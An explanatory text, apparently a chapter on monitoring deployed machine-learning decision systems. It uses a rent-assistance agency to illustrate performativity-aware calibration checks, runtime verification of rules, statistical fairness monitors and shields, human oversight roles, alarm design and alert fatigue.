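Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, ask when a monitor can use only untreated patients and ignore how the others were selected for treatment. An overall error rate is unsuitable because untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks. They propose comparing patients with the same predicted risk, for example by checking whether about 40% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% return. This works under either of two conditions:

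- Among patients with the same predicted risk, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare without it. The monitor can also take recorded facts such as age into account.
- Clinicians do use unrecorded information, but its effect stays constant. If untreated patients are always 3 points healthier than others with the same predicted risk, this difference cancels out when the monitor compares one period with another.

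The agency or hospital cannot verify either condition from its ordinary records. The second condition fails, for instance, if clinicians gradually get better at recognising frail patients.

Feng and colleagues built a CUSUM for this comparison and tested it in simulations with low, medium and high clinician trust. Detection generally took longer as trust increased. When trust was high, a rival method using inverse weighting never detected the decline, even with the exact treatment probabilities. Almost all high-risk patients received treatment, so the few untreated ones had very large weights.

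They then applied their CUSUM to 2,434 patients and a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Monitoring started in December 2019, with a false alarm rate of 20%, and the alarm came in late 2020. Possible causes included a different mix of patients during the pandemic, the effects of the virus on their health, and new practices for giving anti-nausea drugs. If clinicians following the new practices chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records, the untreated group would have changed too, and the alarm might not reflect a worse model. A continually retrained version of the model raised no alarm, but its score for ranking patients by risk rose only from 0.54 to 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing, so a calibration monitor can raise no alarm even when a model is barely useful.

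### Six ways to monitor one model

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compare six procedures for the model that predicts returns to hospital. They combine three conditions to check with two sources of data. In one source, the hospital partly randomises who gets a follow-up appointment, with known probabilities. In the other, clinicians decide freely. The table shows what each combination has to assume:

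| Condition to check | Randomised follow-up | Clinicians decide freely |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk and low-risk predictions are correct often enough on average | Every patient has some chance of each option | The same, and no unrecorded reasons for the choice |
| They are correct often enough in each named subgroup | Every patient has some chance of each option | The same, and no unrecorded reasons for the choice |
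| Predicted risks are not too extreme for any group | Nothing further | No unrecorded reasons for the choice |

When clinicians decide freely, the first two conditions also require a preliminary study of how they respond to the model, because the monitor has to estimate the treatment probabilities. The third needs no such estimates, since it compares each patient's outcome with the risk the model predicted for the treatment the patient received.

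The simulations covered 12 kinds of sudden decline, which differed in size, in the patients affected and in whether the risk changed with or without follow-up. The false alarm rate was set at 10% over 4,000 time points. A naive monitor that ignored performativity was the fastest to detect the decline when it affected all patients, because follow-up had made the model look bad before the decline began. In other settings it was among the slowest.

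Of the methods that accounted for performativity, those checking for extreme predictions were consistently the most likely to detect the decline. Their advantage was greatest when the decline was small or affected few patients. Randomisation gave more patients the less common option, follow-up, so it sped up detection when the risk with follow-up had changed but slowed it down when the risk without follow-up had changed.

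For this model, Feng and colleagues think it is reasonable to check for extreme predictions while clinicians decide freely. The hospital then doesn't need randomisation or a preliminary study. But the check is so strict that a small group with badly calibrated predictions can trigger an alarm, even if those predictions were just as bad on the first day. The hospital may therefore have to recalibrate the model before deployment, so that a later alarm indicates a decline.

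## How are rules and fairness limits checked while decisions are being made?

The rent-assistance agency must keep two invariants: the rule on entitled households and the 5-point limit on the approval gap. Suppose the city also requires it to answer every appeal within 30 days. A monitor can check all three using the agency's event log.

The rules differ in how much of the log the monitor has to read. A single refusal can break the rule on entitled households. The appeal rule is broken when an appeal goes unanswered for 30 days, so the monitor has to check a sequence of events. The approval gap is calculated from many decisions, and chance alone can move it by several points.

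### From a written rule to a monitor

In terms of logged events, the rule on entitled households is that a caseworker must review the application before the agency refuses an entitled household. A runtime verification tool translates this rule into a small state machine, which changes state when a relevant event arrives. The machine needs only three states for each application: not yet reviewed, reviewed, and refused without review.

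After every event, the monitor gives one of three verdicts:

- **Satisfied:** the rule holds whatever happens next.
- **Violated:** nothing that happens later can repair the breach.
- **Undecided:** the verdict still depends on future events.

Here is how the verdicts might develop for one entitled household:

| Day | Event | Refusal rule | Appeal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The household applies | Undecided | Undecided |
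| 3 | A caseworker reviews the application | Satisfied | Undecided |
| 4 | The agency refuses | Satisfied | Undecided |
| 10 | The household appeals | Satisfied | Undecided |
| 41 | None | Satisfied | Violated |
| 45 | The agency answers the appeal | Satisfied | Violated |

The appeal verdict changes on day 41 although no event occurs that day. A monitor that runs only when an event arrives would not detect this breach until day 45, and would never detect it if the agency never answered. Monitoring rules with deadlines therefore requires a clock as well as a log.

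If the caseworkers' computer runs five minutes fast, a review at 9:58 is stamped 10:03, and a refusal at 10:00 wrongly appears to break the rule that review must come first. A missed review is harder to notice, because a caseworker who clicks "reviewed" without opening the file satisfies the rule as written.

### Rules that no record can settle

For a single application or appeal, the verdict usually arrives within weeks. A rule about everything the agency will ever do is different, because the log at any moment covers only part of the system's life:

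| Rule for the whole life of the system | Can a finite log prove a violation? | Can a finite log prove that the rule is satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency never refuses an entitled household without a caseworker | Yes | No |
| Every appeal gets an answer within 30 days | Yes | No |
| The agency publishes an audit at some point | No | Yes |
| Every appeal gets an answer at some point | No | No |

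A monitor can never decide whether a system follows the rule that every appeal must eventually get an answer. An appeal that has been open for six years might be answered tomorrow, so the log doesn't prove a violation. A log in which every appeal has an answer doesn't prove compliance either, because the next appeal might never get one. Computer scientists call a rule monitorable if every finite log has some possible continuation that would settle whether the rule was followed or broken. This rule isn't monitorable, but adding a deadline would make it so.

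The underlying distinction is between safety properties, whose violation shows at some finite time, and liveness properties, which only the infinite run can settle (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, *Energy Shields for Fairness*, 2026). After five years without an unlawful refusal, the first rule could still be broken, so an auditor can report only that no breach has occurred so far.

### Assertions on model outputs

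An assertion is a condition that a program checks at a particular point while it runs. Data schemas place such conditions on inputs, and the agency can also place them on the model's outputs. The probabilities of the three need bands should add up to 1. A prediction set should contain at least one band, because the agency can't apply its rules to an empty set. If a household's income falls and nothing else changes, its predicted need should not fall. The monitor has to run the model a second time on an altered record to check this last condition.

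Some assertions compare several outputs. In 2020 Daniel Kang and colleagues at Stanford described assertions for software that detects objects in video. If a car appears, vanishes for one frame and then returns, the software has probably made a detection error. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from lending, a condition that checks whether, within the last ten events, two applicants with the same credit score but from different groups received different decisions.

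A failed assertion does not always indicate an error. If a language model reads a payslip and returns a net income above the gross income, it has probably misread the page, but a tax refund can produce the same figures, so it is sensible to send the payslip to a caseworker instead of rejecting it. Passing every assertion shows only that the outputs are consistent. For example, a model that puts every household in the "low need" band satisfies all the conditions above, as long as its probabilities sum to one.

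### Estimating the approval gap

The fairness monitors of Henzinger, Kueffner, Mallik and their colleagues keep counters, because a state machine with a fixed number of states cannot track an approval rate. The monitors treat the decision-maker as an unknown source of events, such as "applicant from group A, approved". They need no access to the model, so an outside watchdog could run them.

For each group, the monitor updates the approval rate after every decision:

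new rate = (old rate · (n − 1) + x) / n

Here n is the number of decisions in the group so far, and x is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The estimated gap is the difference between the two rates.

Suppose that after 1,000 decisions in each group, the approval rates are 62% and 51%. The 11-point gap describes those 2,000 decisions exactly. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) distinguish this measure of past outcomes from the probabilities behind them. If the city limits the gap in decisions actually made in a quarter, and these are the quarter's decisions, the agency has broken the limit. But chance could explain part of the gap if the limit applies instead to the system's tendency to approve one group more often than the other.

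In that case, the monitor needs an error bound. Hoeffding's inequality, which also bounded the error on held-out cases, gives each rate a two-sided margin of

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

To be 95% confident overall, the agency sets δ, the tolerated probability of error, to 2.5% for each group. This gives a margin of 4.7 points for each rate and 9.4 points for the gap, so the true gap lies between 1.6 and 20.4 points. The agency can conclude that there is a gap, but not that it exceeds the 5-point limit.

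Adding two separate margins is simple, but it makes the combined margin wider than necessary. Aws Albarghouthi and Samuel Vinitsky, who pioneered fairness monitoring in 2019, combined intervals this way. Henzinger and colleagues instead pair each decision in one group with a decision in the other and estimate the difference directly, which would reduce the agency's margin to 8.6 points. If the decisions in the two groups are independent, a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 6.1 points. The interval would still start at 4.9 points, just below the limit.

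Henzinger and colleagues call a monitor with such margins pointwise sound, because they hold only for one planned check. As in the test for harmful shifts, repeated checks need a wider margin, which makes the monitor uniformly sound:

√(1.1 · (2 · ln(π · ln(n) / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / n)

For the agency, this gives ±9.8 points for each rate and ±19.6 for the gap, so the interval for the gap runs from −8.6 to 30.6 points. Because that interval includes zero, even a dashboard that updates after every decision could not yet show that a gap exists.

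### Small groups and missing group labels

The wait for a clear answer depends mostly on the smaller group. The table shows how long the agency would need to prove a breach of the 5-point limit if the observed gap stayed at 11 points and the agency added the two groups' margins:

| Applications per week | One planned check | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from each group | 2.4 weeks | 11 weeks |
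| 100 from one group, 1,900 from the other | 9 weeks | 43 weeks |

A gap only slightly above the limit takes much longer to prove. If the observed gap were 6 points, the margin of error would have to shrink from 6 points to 1, so a planned check would need 36 times as many decisions. Collecting them would take more than six years for the small group. A city that wants to protect small groups may have to act on weaker evidence, for example by asking caseworkers to review a sample of refusals once the estimate passes 5 points.

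Many agencies don't record ethnicity or disability, so the monitor can't compare those groups. The agency could guess group membership from names or postcodes, but wrong guesses mix the groups and usually make the gap look smaller. If the groups are equally large and the guess is wrong for 20% of each, regardless of the decision, the measured gap is only 60% of the true one. A true gap of 8 points then appears as 4.8, which is within the limit. Asking a random sample of applicants avoids this error, but it leaves fewer cases, and the result depends on who is willing to answer.

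### Choosing which gap to limit

A limit on the difference between two groups' approval rates is a form of demographic parity. Disparate impact is the ratio of those rates. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who truly qualify, such as borrowers who would repay, so a monitor can't compute it until outcomes are known.

Satisfying one measure can break another. Suppose 100 households from each group apply and the agency can afford 100 grants. In group A, 60 households truly qualify, and in group B, 40 do:

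| | Grants to A | Grants to B | Gap in approval rates | Gap among households that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every qualifying household gets a grant | 60 | 40 | 20 points | 0 points |
| The agency meets the 5-point limit | 52 | 48 | 4 points | 13 points |

To meet the limit, the agency refuses eight qualifying households in group A and approves eight in group B that do not qualify. The limit may still be justified, because the 60 and 40 are themselves unfair figures if the agency's definition of need overlooks hardships that are more common in group B. But a monitor can only check the measure that somebody has chosen, and a system that passes on that measure may still fail on others.

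### Experiments with fixed systems

In the simplest case, the probabilities behind the decisions never change and the monitor observes every relevant event. Henzinger and colleagues tested this case on simulated Markov chains, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current one. In their lending simulation, an applicant from one of two groups arrives, the bank grants or refuses a loan, and the borrower repays or defaults.

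In the admissions simulation, a college sets a minimum grade, and qualified students can spend money on private lessons to reach it. The monitor estimates the "social burden", the average amount qualified students spend.

| Simulation | Measure | Average time per update | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, biased bank | Demographic parity | 13.0 microseconds | 15 |
| Lending, fair bank | Equal opportunity | 21.6 microseconds | 29 |
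| Admissions | Social burden | 53.8 microseconds | 46 |

The 95% intervals, averaged over ten runs, were centred on the true values. Almost any office has enough computing power to run the monitors, and the wait for enough decisions matters far more than computing time. The experiments don't show how well the proofs' assumption about the data fits a real bank, because the test data came from the same kind of process that the proofs assume.

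### Systems that change

A decision system may change when its developers retrain it or when its decisions affect the population, and no monitor can handle every possible change. In a counterexample by Cano and colleagues, adapted here to loans, a bank refuses the first k applicants and approves everyone after that. While the refusals continue, nothing in the monitor's data shows whether they will ever stop, so the monitor cannot determine whether the long-run approval rate is 0% or 100%.

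Monitoring becomes possible again if each event changes the population by a known amount. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, apply this idea to the average credit score of each group. In their model, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 1 point and a default lowers it by 1, within a minimum and a maximum. In a group of 1,000 people, one repayment thus raises the average by 0.001. Let xₛ be the score of the s-th applicant from the group and Dₛ the total change in the group's average before that applicant arrived. The monitor estimates the current average as

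(1/t) · Σ (xₛ − Dₛ) + Dₜ

The monitor subtracts the known changes from every observation, so that all the observations refer to the starting population. It then averages them and adds the changes back. An ordinary average of the scores would lag behind, because it would mix old scores with new ones.

The monitor was tested on two simulated banks. One only maximised its own reward, while the other also gave creditworthy applicants from both groups the same chance of a loan, a rule called equal opportunity. The monitor took about 3 microseconds per update, and its intervals matched the true gap in average credit scores between the groups throughout. In the long run, the bank that only maximised its reward was fairer by this measure. Equal opportunity can lead a bank to lend more to people in the disadvantaged group who then default, and each default lowers their scores further.

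Earlier simulations had shown this effect. A monitor could detect it as it happens, but only if someone knows how each decision changes the population and the bank learns quickly who has repaid. A rent-assistance agency would struggle to meet the first condition, because nobody knows how much one grant changes a group's average need.

### Systems that a monitor sees only in part

An outside monitor may see each applicant's group and the decision but not the credit score. This makes fairness harder to estimate because the hidden facts can link one decision to the next, so the decisions the monitor sees may not be independent (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023, *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*).

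Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10%, and a hidden process rarely switches between them, with the same probability in each direction. In the long run, half the tosses are heads, but a monitor designed for a single fixed coin may see 1,000 tosses of the first coin and report a strong bias with high confidence.

To avoid this, the monitor needs an upper limit on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the system's starting point continues to affect its behaviour. It also assumes that the system has already settled into its long-run behaviour and does not move in a fixed cycle. The error margin grows with the square root of the limit, so a limit 100 times higher makes the margin ten times as wide.

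Monitoring can require an enormous number of observations. In a simulated lending system with 171 hidden states, Henzinger and colleagues used a cautious limit of about 170,590 steps. The monitor would need about 4 billion observations to estimate, within 0.1, the difference between the share of all applications that were approved and came from group A and the share that were approved and came from group B. It would need about a trillion for the difference in approval rates, because each rate is one uncertain number divided by another, which magnifies the error. At 2,000 applications a week, the agency would take more than 10,000 years to collect even 4 billion observations.

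The estimates were much better than these figures suggest. After about 700 million steps they had nearly reached the true values, but the 95% interval still covered every possible gap from −1 to 1. Much of this width comes from the cautious upper limit on the mixing time. In a smaller artificial example, the general formula gave a limit of 205 steps, although 7.45 was enough. Using the lower figure makes the interval about five times narrower. Nobody is likely to know the mixing time of a real city's applicants, so the practical remedy for an agency is to give the watchdog more of the data.

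### Preventing a breach instead of reporting it

If a monitor only reports breaches, the agency learns of an unlawful refusal after the letter has gone out. Software can easily prevent this by holding every refusal of an entitled household until a caseworker has reviewed it. The review takes some caseworker time and causes a short delay, so there is little reason to use a monitor that only reports.

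Software cannot prevent a late appeal decision in the same way, because it cannot produce a considered answer. It can warn the office on day 20 or automatically grant the appeal on day 30. Automatic approval guarantees that the agency follows the rule, but some unfounded appeals will succeed.

To prevent an approval gap, software has to change decisions, and computer scientists call a program that does this a shield. The simplest shield changes a decision only when that decision would cross the limit. In an example from Cano and colleagues' work on energy shields, the share of positive decisions must stay between 40% and 60%, and it is exactly 40% after 100 decisions. Another negative decision would lower it to 39.6%, so the shield turns the next negative decision into a positive one. If these were applications, the 101st applicant would be approved because of their place in the queue.

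Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, plan ahead to keep the number or cost of changes low. Their shield sees each applicant's group, the model's recommendation and the cost of overriding it. It works backwards from the end of a period of, say, 100 decisions. An ending within the limit has a future cost of 0, and any other ending has an infinite cost. For each earlier point, the shield computes

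expected cost = average over possible next applicants of min(cost after keeping the recommendation, cost after changing it + price of the change)

The shield then always chooses the option expected to require fewer changes. Computing such a shield took about a second because it depends only on the counts in each group, not the order of past decisions. The shield needs an estimate of who will apply. If that estimate is wrong, the shield makes more changes than necessary, but the period still ends within the limit.

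The shields were tested on four standard datasets about income, criminal justice, credit and bank marketing. Without a shield, the models broke the fairness limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. With a shield, they always met the limit at the end of the period.

With a limit of 10 percentage points, the effect of the shields on accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 8.7 points for demographic parity, and from a loss of 1.6 points to a loss of 60.5 points for equal opportunity. The paper describes the loss as small in most cases, but for equal opportunity it exceeded 16 points in four of the seven combinations of dataset and group. A likely reason is that the shield must guarantee equal treatment of qualified applicants before it can identify them, and approving everybody or nobody is a safe way to do that.

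A shield that works for one period may fail over several. Suppose both groups have an approval rate of 20% in the first month and 80% in the second, so the gap is zero each time:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 2 of 10 approved | 18 of 90 approved |
| Second month | 72 of 90 approved | 8 of 10 approved |
| Both months | 74 of 100 approved | 26 of 100 approved |

Over the two months combined, the gap is 48 points. Cano and colleagues propose two shields to address this. One keeps both groups' approval rates inside the same narrow band in every period. The other recomputes its plan at the start of each period, taking past decisions into account. In tests over ten periods, the recomputed shield met the limit in every run for both fairness measures. The fixed-band shield met it in 83% of runs for demographic parity and 56% for equal opportunity.

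Both shields stop intervening when a group appears too rarely for them to guarantee the fairness limit. With a band 5 points wide, the fixed-band shield needs at least 20 applicants from each group in every period. People in the smallest groups can therefore lose the shield's protection, and they also wait longest for a monitor to prove a gap.

### Who bears the cost of a shield

An energy shield changes decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the gap moves away from its target. This avoids a sudden switch from no intervention to full control. Cano and colleagues prove that if a fixed share p of decisions is positive and the target is μ, the shield changes a fraction |p − μ| of all decisions in the long run. Lowering the share from 65% to 50% therefore requires changing 15% of decisions. If p changes unpredictably, the shield can still keep the share within a range, but it cannot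 guarantee that the share settles at the target.

For two groups, their formula shows what this would mean for the agency. Suppose the system's true approval rates are 62% and 51%, with 1,000 applicants a week from each group. To bring the gap down to 5 points, the shield would reverse about 5.4% of approvals in group A and 5.4% of refusals in group B. The agency could instead change only refusals in group B:

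| | Approvals turned into refusals | Refusals turned into approvals | Approval rates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 34 a week, all in group A | 26 a week, all in group B | 58.6% and 53.6% |
| Changing refusals only | None | 60 a week, all in group B | 62% and 57% |

Either way, the agency changes 60 decisions a week. With the energy shield, 34 households that would have received help lose it because of their group and a random draw. Changing only refusals spares those households but requires money for 60 more grants a week. Neither option shows why group B has a lower approval rate or helps the households the agency refused before installing the shield.

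A shield that corrects a cumulative gap can favour later applicants over earlier ones, so most of the households that benefit are not the ones that missed out. If group A's approval rate were 50% all year and group B's were 35% in the first half, group B would need a rate of 55% in the second half to reduce the yearly gap to 5 points, assuming each group had the same number of applicants in both halves.

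Cano and colleagues suggest that where experts make the final decision, a shield could adjust the model's recommendations before the experts see them. Caseworkers would then need to know which recommendations the shield had changed, or they might mistake a random reversal for evidence about the household. The shield must also run before the check on entitled households, because otherwise it could turn an approval into a refusal that no caseworker has seen.

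## What do overseers need in order to act on an alarm?

Most alarms at the rent-assistance agency need a person to act on them. Software can hold back an unlawful refusal by itself, but it can't call the income register, decide which households can wait, or judge whether repaired data are sound. An alarm achieves nothing if the person responding doesn't understand it, can't stop the system, or has learned to ignore alarms.

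### From approving decisions to supervising a system

Under the agency's rule on entitled households, a refusal waits until a caseworker has reviewed it. The duty officer receives the alarms, but the system decides about 400 applications a day whether or not the officer acts. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines such roles by their causal effect. The caseworker is "in the loop" because the process can't produce a refusal without the review. The duty officer is "on the loop" because the process produces decisions by default and the officer can prevent or change them.

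The difference matters most when nobody acts. A refusal waits if the caseworker is ill, but 400 decisions a day go out unsupervised if the duty officer is. A well-known scale of automation puts "the computer acts if the human approves" one level below "the human has a limited time to veto". Baum and Laux argue that the human role changes in kind between those two levels, although the two screens might look almost the same.

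Baum and Laux use the term "human oversight" only when people are systematically prepared to monitor a system and are in a position to intervene and substantially reduce its risks. A caseworker who has to approve every refusal, but does so without reading the file, isn't overseeing the process.

They also distinguish when a person on the loop can intervene:

- **Synchronous:** before a decision takes effect.
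- **Asynchronous:** after it, by changing how the system makes later decisions.
- **Anticipatory:** in advance, by setting limits on what the system may do, and revising them in the light of experience.

Whether an officer can stop a refusal depends on whether the alarm arrives before the letter goes out, not on how many hours have passed. If the agency posts its letters at 17:00, an officer who receives an alarm at 14:00 can still stop that day's refusals. If the software emails each letter as soon as it decides, the officer can only correct later decisions. Holding refusals overnight is therefore an easy way to give the officer more control.

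One person can't do all of this. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose at least three layers of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. At the agency, the duty officer would stop individual decisions, the developers would look for drift over weeks and retrain the model, and a compliance officer would enforce legal and contractual duties. They also tried out a template for documenting such arrangements on four cases: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

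### Knowledge, power, time, competence and motive

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. An overseer can do this reliably only if some available action would avert the harm, the overseer knows about the risk and the action, is able to carry it out, and wants to. They call these conditions causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Gaube and colleagues add practical requirements such as skill, permission and enough time. A monitor can help with each condition but can't satisfy any of them alone:

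| Condition | What a monitor can supply | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system's state | Which check failed, since when, and which decisions it affects | The cause, or facts that no record contains |
| Power to change it | A stop control, and confirmation that the stop worked | Permission to use it, or staff for manual review |
| Time | An early alarm, and an automatic hold on decisions | Faster human judgment |
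| Competence | Instructions, records of past faults, practice alarms | Experience in assessing households |
| Motive | Evidence that earlier interventions helped | Managers who accept delays |

Gaube and colleagues divide the first condition into three steps: having the information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. The officer may never open the dashboard page that shows the age of the income data. Or they may see "39 hours" and assume that the register was closed for a public holiday.

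Overseers can also have less power than they appear to. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. An officer who can only recommend a pause to a manager who is away until Monday can't stop Wednesday's letters. Even an officer with the power to stop letters can't act in time if investigating an alarm takes 45 minutes and letters go out every half-hour, unless the software holds them during the investigation.

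The system itself can reduce caseworkers' competence. Caseworkers who rarely assess a household from scratch get less practice at it, and Gaube and colleagues cite evidence of such deskilling even in safety-critical work. The random audits that the agency needs to measure its error rate would also keep caseworkers in practice.

Overseers' motive to act on an alarm depends largely on their managers. If managers judge the duty officer by the length of the queue, even justified stops count against the officer. Gaube and colleagues give the similar example of productivity targets that reward people for accepting a system's outputs quickly.

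### A usable alarm

A message that reads "Data quality warning: income table" leaves the officer to find out everything that matters. Suppose that early on a Wednesday the nightly load copies the previous night's file again, so the newest income records are from Monday evening. A usable alarm would contain the following:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumption checked | Income records are current to the end of the last working day |
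| Signal and update rate | Time of the newest record, checked every hour |
| Limit | Must be from Tuesday; is from Monday at 18:00 |
| Guarantee affected | The prediction sets' 90% coverage |
| Required response and deadline | Caseworkers start reviewing held refusals by 09:00 |
| Person with authority | Duty officer; the deputy, if the officer has not accepted the alarm by 08:30 |

Five of these items follow the list in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*. The guarantee is a useful addition because it shows the officer what they can still rely on. For example, the rule on entitled households still works if legal entitlements come from another database.

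The item in the last row helps prevent a common failure, in which nobody acts on an alarm. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues note that monitoring depends on clear responsibilities and escalation procedures as well as accurate detection. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording when authority passes to someone and whether that person accepted it, because otherwise each party may expect the other to act. Sending an alarm to a shared mailbox with six readers doesn't meet this standard, because it doesn't record which of them has accepted authority to act.

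### From stale incomes to normal service

The agency can't wait for the officer to wake up, so the software makes the first move:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 02:00 | The load finishes without an error but copies the old file |
| Wednesday 03:00 | The hourly check fails; the software holds all refusals and alerts the duty officer |
| Wednesday 08:20 | The officer accepts the alarm and telephones the register |
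| Wednesday 09:00 | Caseworkers start reviewing the held refusals |
| Thursday 02:00 | The next load brings Wednesday's records |
| Thursday 03:00 | The hourly check passes, but the hold remains |
| Thursday 10:00 | The register confirms that Tuesday's records have also arrived; the officer ends the hold |

During the fallback, the software continues to send approvals because a wrongful approval costs the agency money, whereas a wrongful refusal would harm a household that has just lost its income. Another agency might choose differently, but it should decide before an alarm occurs.

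The fallback needs enough staff. The system refuses about 800 of a week's 2,000 applications, or 160 a day. If caseworkers can review only 100 a day, the queue grows by 60 a day and reaches 300 after a working week. The plan therefore needs to set a queue length at which the agency borrows staff or warns applicants of delays. Caseworkers also have to ask applicants for current payslips, because the register is the source that failed.

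A technical fallback also has drawbacks. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) kept an older or simpler model ready in case the main one failed. Such a model may be less accurate, so a false alarm that activates it can make decisions worse. Maintaining many backup versions is also hard work.

The hold has to continue after the check passes on Thursday morning, because the check looks only at the newest record. Wednesday's records satisfy it even if Tuesday's never arrived. If the system had restarted automatically, it could have refused a household that lost its income on Tuesday, and no alarm would have followed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends resuming only after someone has resolved the problem and renewed the system's authority to act. It also recommends limiting the number of automatic recovery attempts. For example, the agency might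 let the software retry a failed load three times before it calls the officer.

After ending the hold, the agency still has to rescore the 60 refusals in the queue with current incomes and check Wednesday's 240 or so approvals. Some of those approvals will turn out to be wrong, so the agency needs a rule on whether to withdraw them. It should also record the incident even if no household suffered, because a near miss can reveal a weakness before it does harm.

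### What a dashboard should show

A dashboard can be accurate and still mislead, especially when it reduces a measurement to a green light:

| Display | What it may hide | Better display |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gap 4 points, green | With 200 decisions per group, the true gap could be anywhere from about −6 to 14 points | The range, and "not yet settled" |
| Coverage 90%, green | Four-fifths of applicants have 95% coverage and the rest 70% | Coverage and number of cases for each group |
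| Latest coverage 90%, green | The outcomes belong to decisions made 90 days ago | The dates of those decisions |
| 199 of 200 checks passed | The failed check concerns the incomes behind every decision | The failed check first, with the decisions it affects |
| No alarms today | The monitor crashed at 04:00 | Time of the last completed check |

The crashed monitor is the easiest of these problems to overlook, because it raises no alarms, just like a working monitor when nothing is wrong. A second, simple program on another computer can raise an alarm if the monitor has produced no result for two hours. This doesn't show that the alarm reaches anyone, so the agency should occasionally give the monitor an artificially old record and see who responds. While the central monitor is down, the scoring program's own check of each record's age gives applicants some protection, provided the program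 holds the refusal whenever it can't read the age.

Extra detail can mislead overseers. If a dashboard shows 40 groups, an officer who investigates the most extreme one each week will often be looking at random variation, so the agency should choose the groups in advance and correct for multiple tests.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested how data aggregation affects people who choose job applicants with the help of a dashboard. Half the participants saw highly aggregated data, and they spent less time on the page displaying it than the other half, who saw less aggregated data. Kupfer and colleagues recommend less aggregation, but time spent on a page is weak evidence that people would catch more errors. Participants who checked more thoroughly did, however, choose more suitable applicants.

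### The arithmetic of alarm overload

Suppose the agency runs 200 checks a day, each with a false alarm rate of 1%. That produces two false alarms a day, or 40 in 20 days. If a real fault occurs once every 20 days and the monitor catches 90% of faults, it produces 0.9 real alarms in the same period. The share of alarms that are real is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 40) = 2.2%

If each investigation takes half an hour, staff spend about 23 hours for every real fault they find. An officer on duty for seven days investigates about 14 false alarms and has only a 28% chance of seeing a real one, so most officers would finish the week with no evidence that alarms matter. An officer who skips half of the alarms at random lowers the detection rate from 90% to 45%, even though ignoring alarms looks reasonable to someone who has seen only false ones.

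The agency has several ways to improve the ratio:

| Arrangement | False alarms in 20 days | Real alarms in 20 days | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 checks, 1% false alarm rate | 40 | 0.9 | 2% |
| Only the 50 most useful checks | 10 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 200 checks, 0.1% false alarm rate | 4 | 0.9 | 18% |
| 200 checks at 1%, alarm only after two failures on consecutive days | 0.4 | 0.81 | 67% |

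These figures are optimistic. The second row holds only if the 150 discarded checks would have caught no additional faults, and the third only if a stricter limit misses no more faults. The last row holds only if errors on consecutive days are independent, but if the students who apply every September trigger a check on Monday, they will probably trigger it again on Tuesday. Waiting for a second failure also lets another 400 decisions go out.

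Checks of plain facts, such as the date of the newest record, don't need such confirmation because chance plays little part in them. The agency can let them trigger an automatic hold at once and list unusual but uncertain statistics for the weekly meeting. Alert thresholds remain difficult to set. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, respondents described them as a particular challenge when setting up monitoring tools, and also reported extra work and alert fatigue.

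Nine of the engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* said that teams often put alerts on every input and output column. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could recall only one critical alert in years. Another described an internal tool for reducing the noise, which might show that an alert had occurred 1,000 times and that staff had ignored it 45% of the time. New colleagues at that company began by shadowing someone else because they found their first week on call so frightening. No participant reported finding the right alert settings.

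The percentages are rough because they come from interviewees' recollections, and an alert that needs no immediate action may still be correct. But the consequence is still serious. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later version of the study, reports that engineers silenced alerts, which could hide real drops in performance.

Large computer systems have the same problem on another scale. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a cloud system whose more than 10,000 rules produced 300,000 alerts a day. A learned filter cut these by 95%, which still left about ten a minute. A second program groups the remaining alerts by minute and decides whether an engineer needs to act, with a reported accuracy of 98%. At one decision a minute, that means about 29 wrong decisions a day, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how many of them are missed emergencies.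 The software also proposed more than 300 changes to the alert rules, and engineers adopted nearly 100. Removing a bad rule is a more lasting remedy than filtering its alerts, because the filter is another model that somebody has to monitor.

### Why people stop checking

A system that seldom fails creates the opposite difficulty. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

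After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. The problem therefore depended on competing work, so a duty officer who also carries a full caseload may miss failures.

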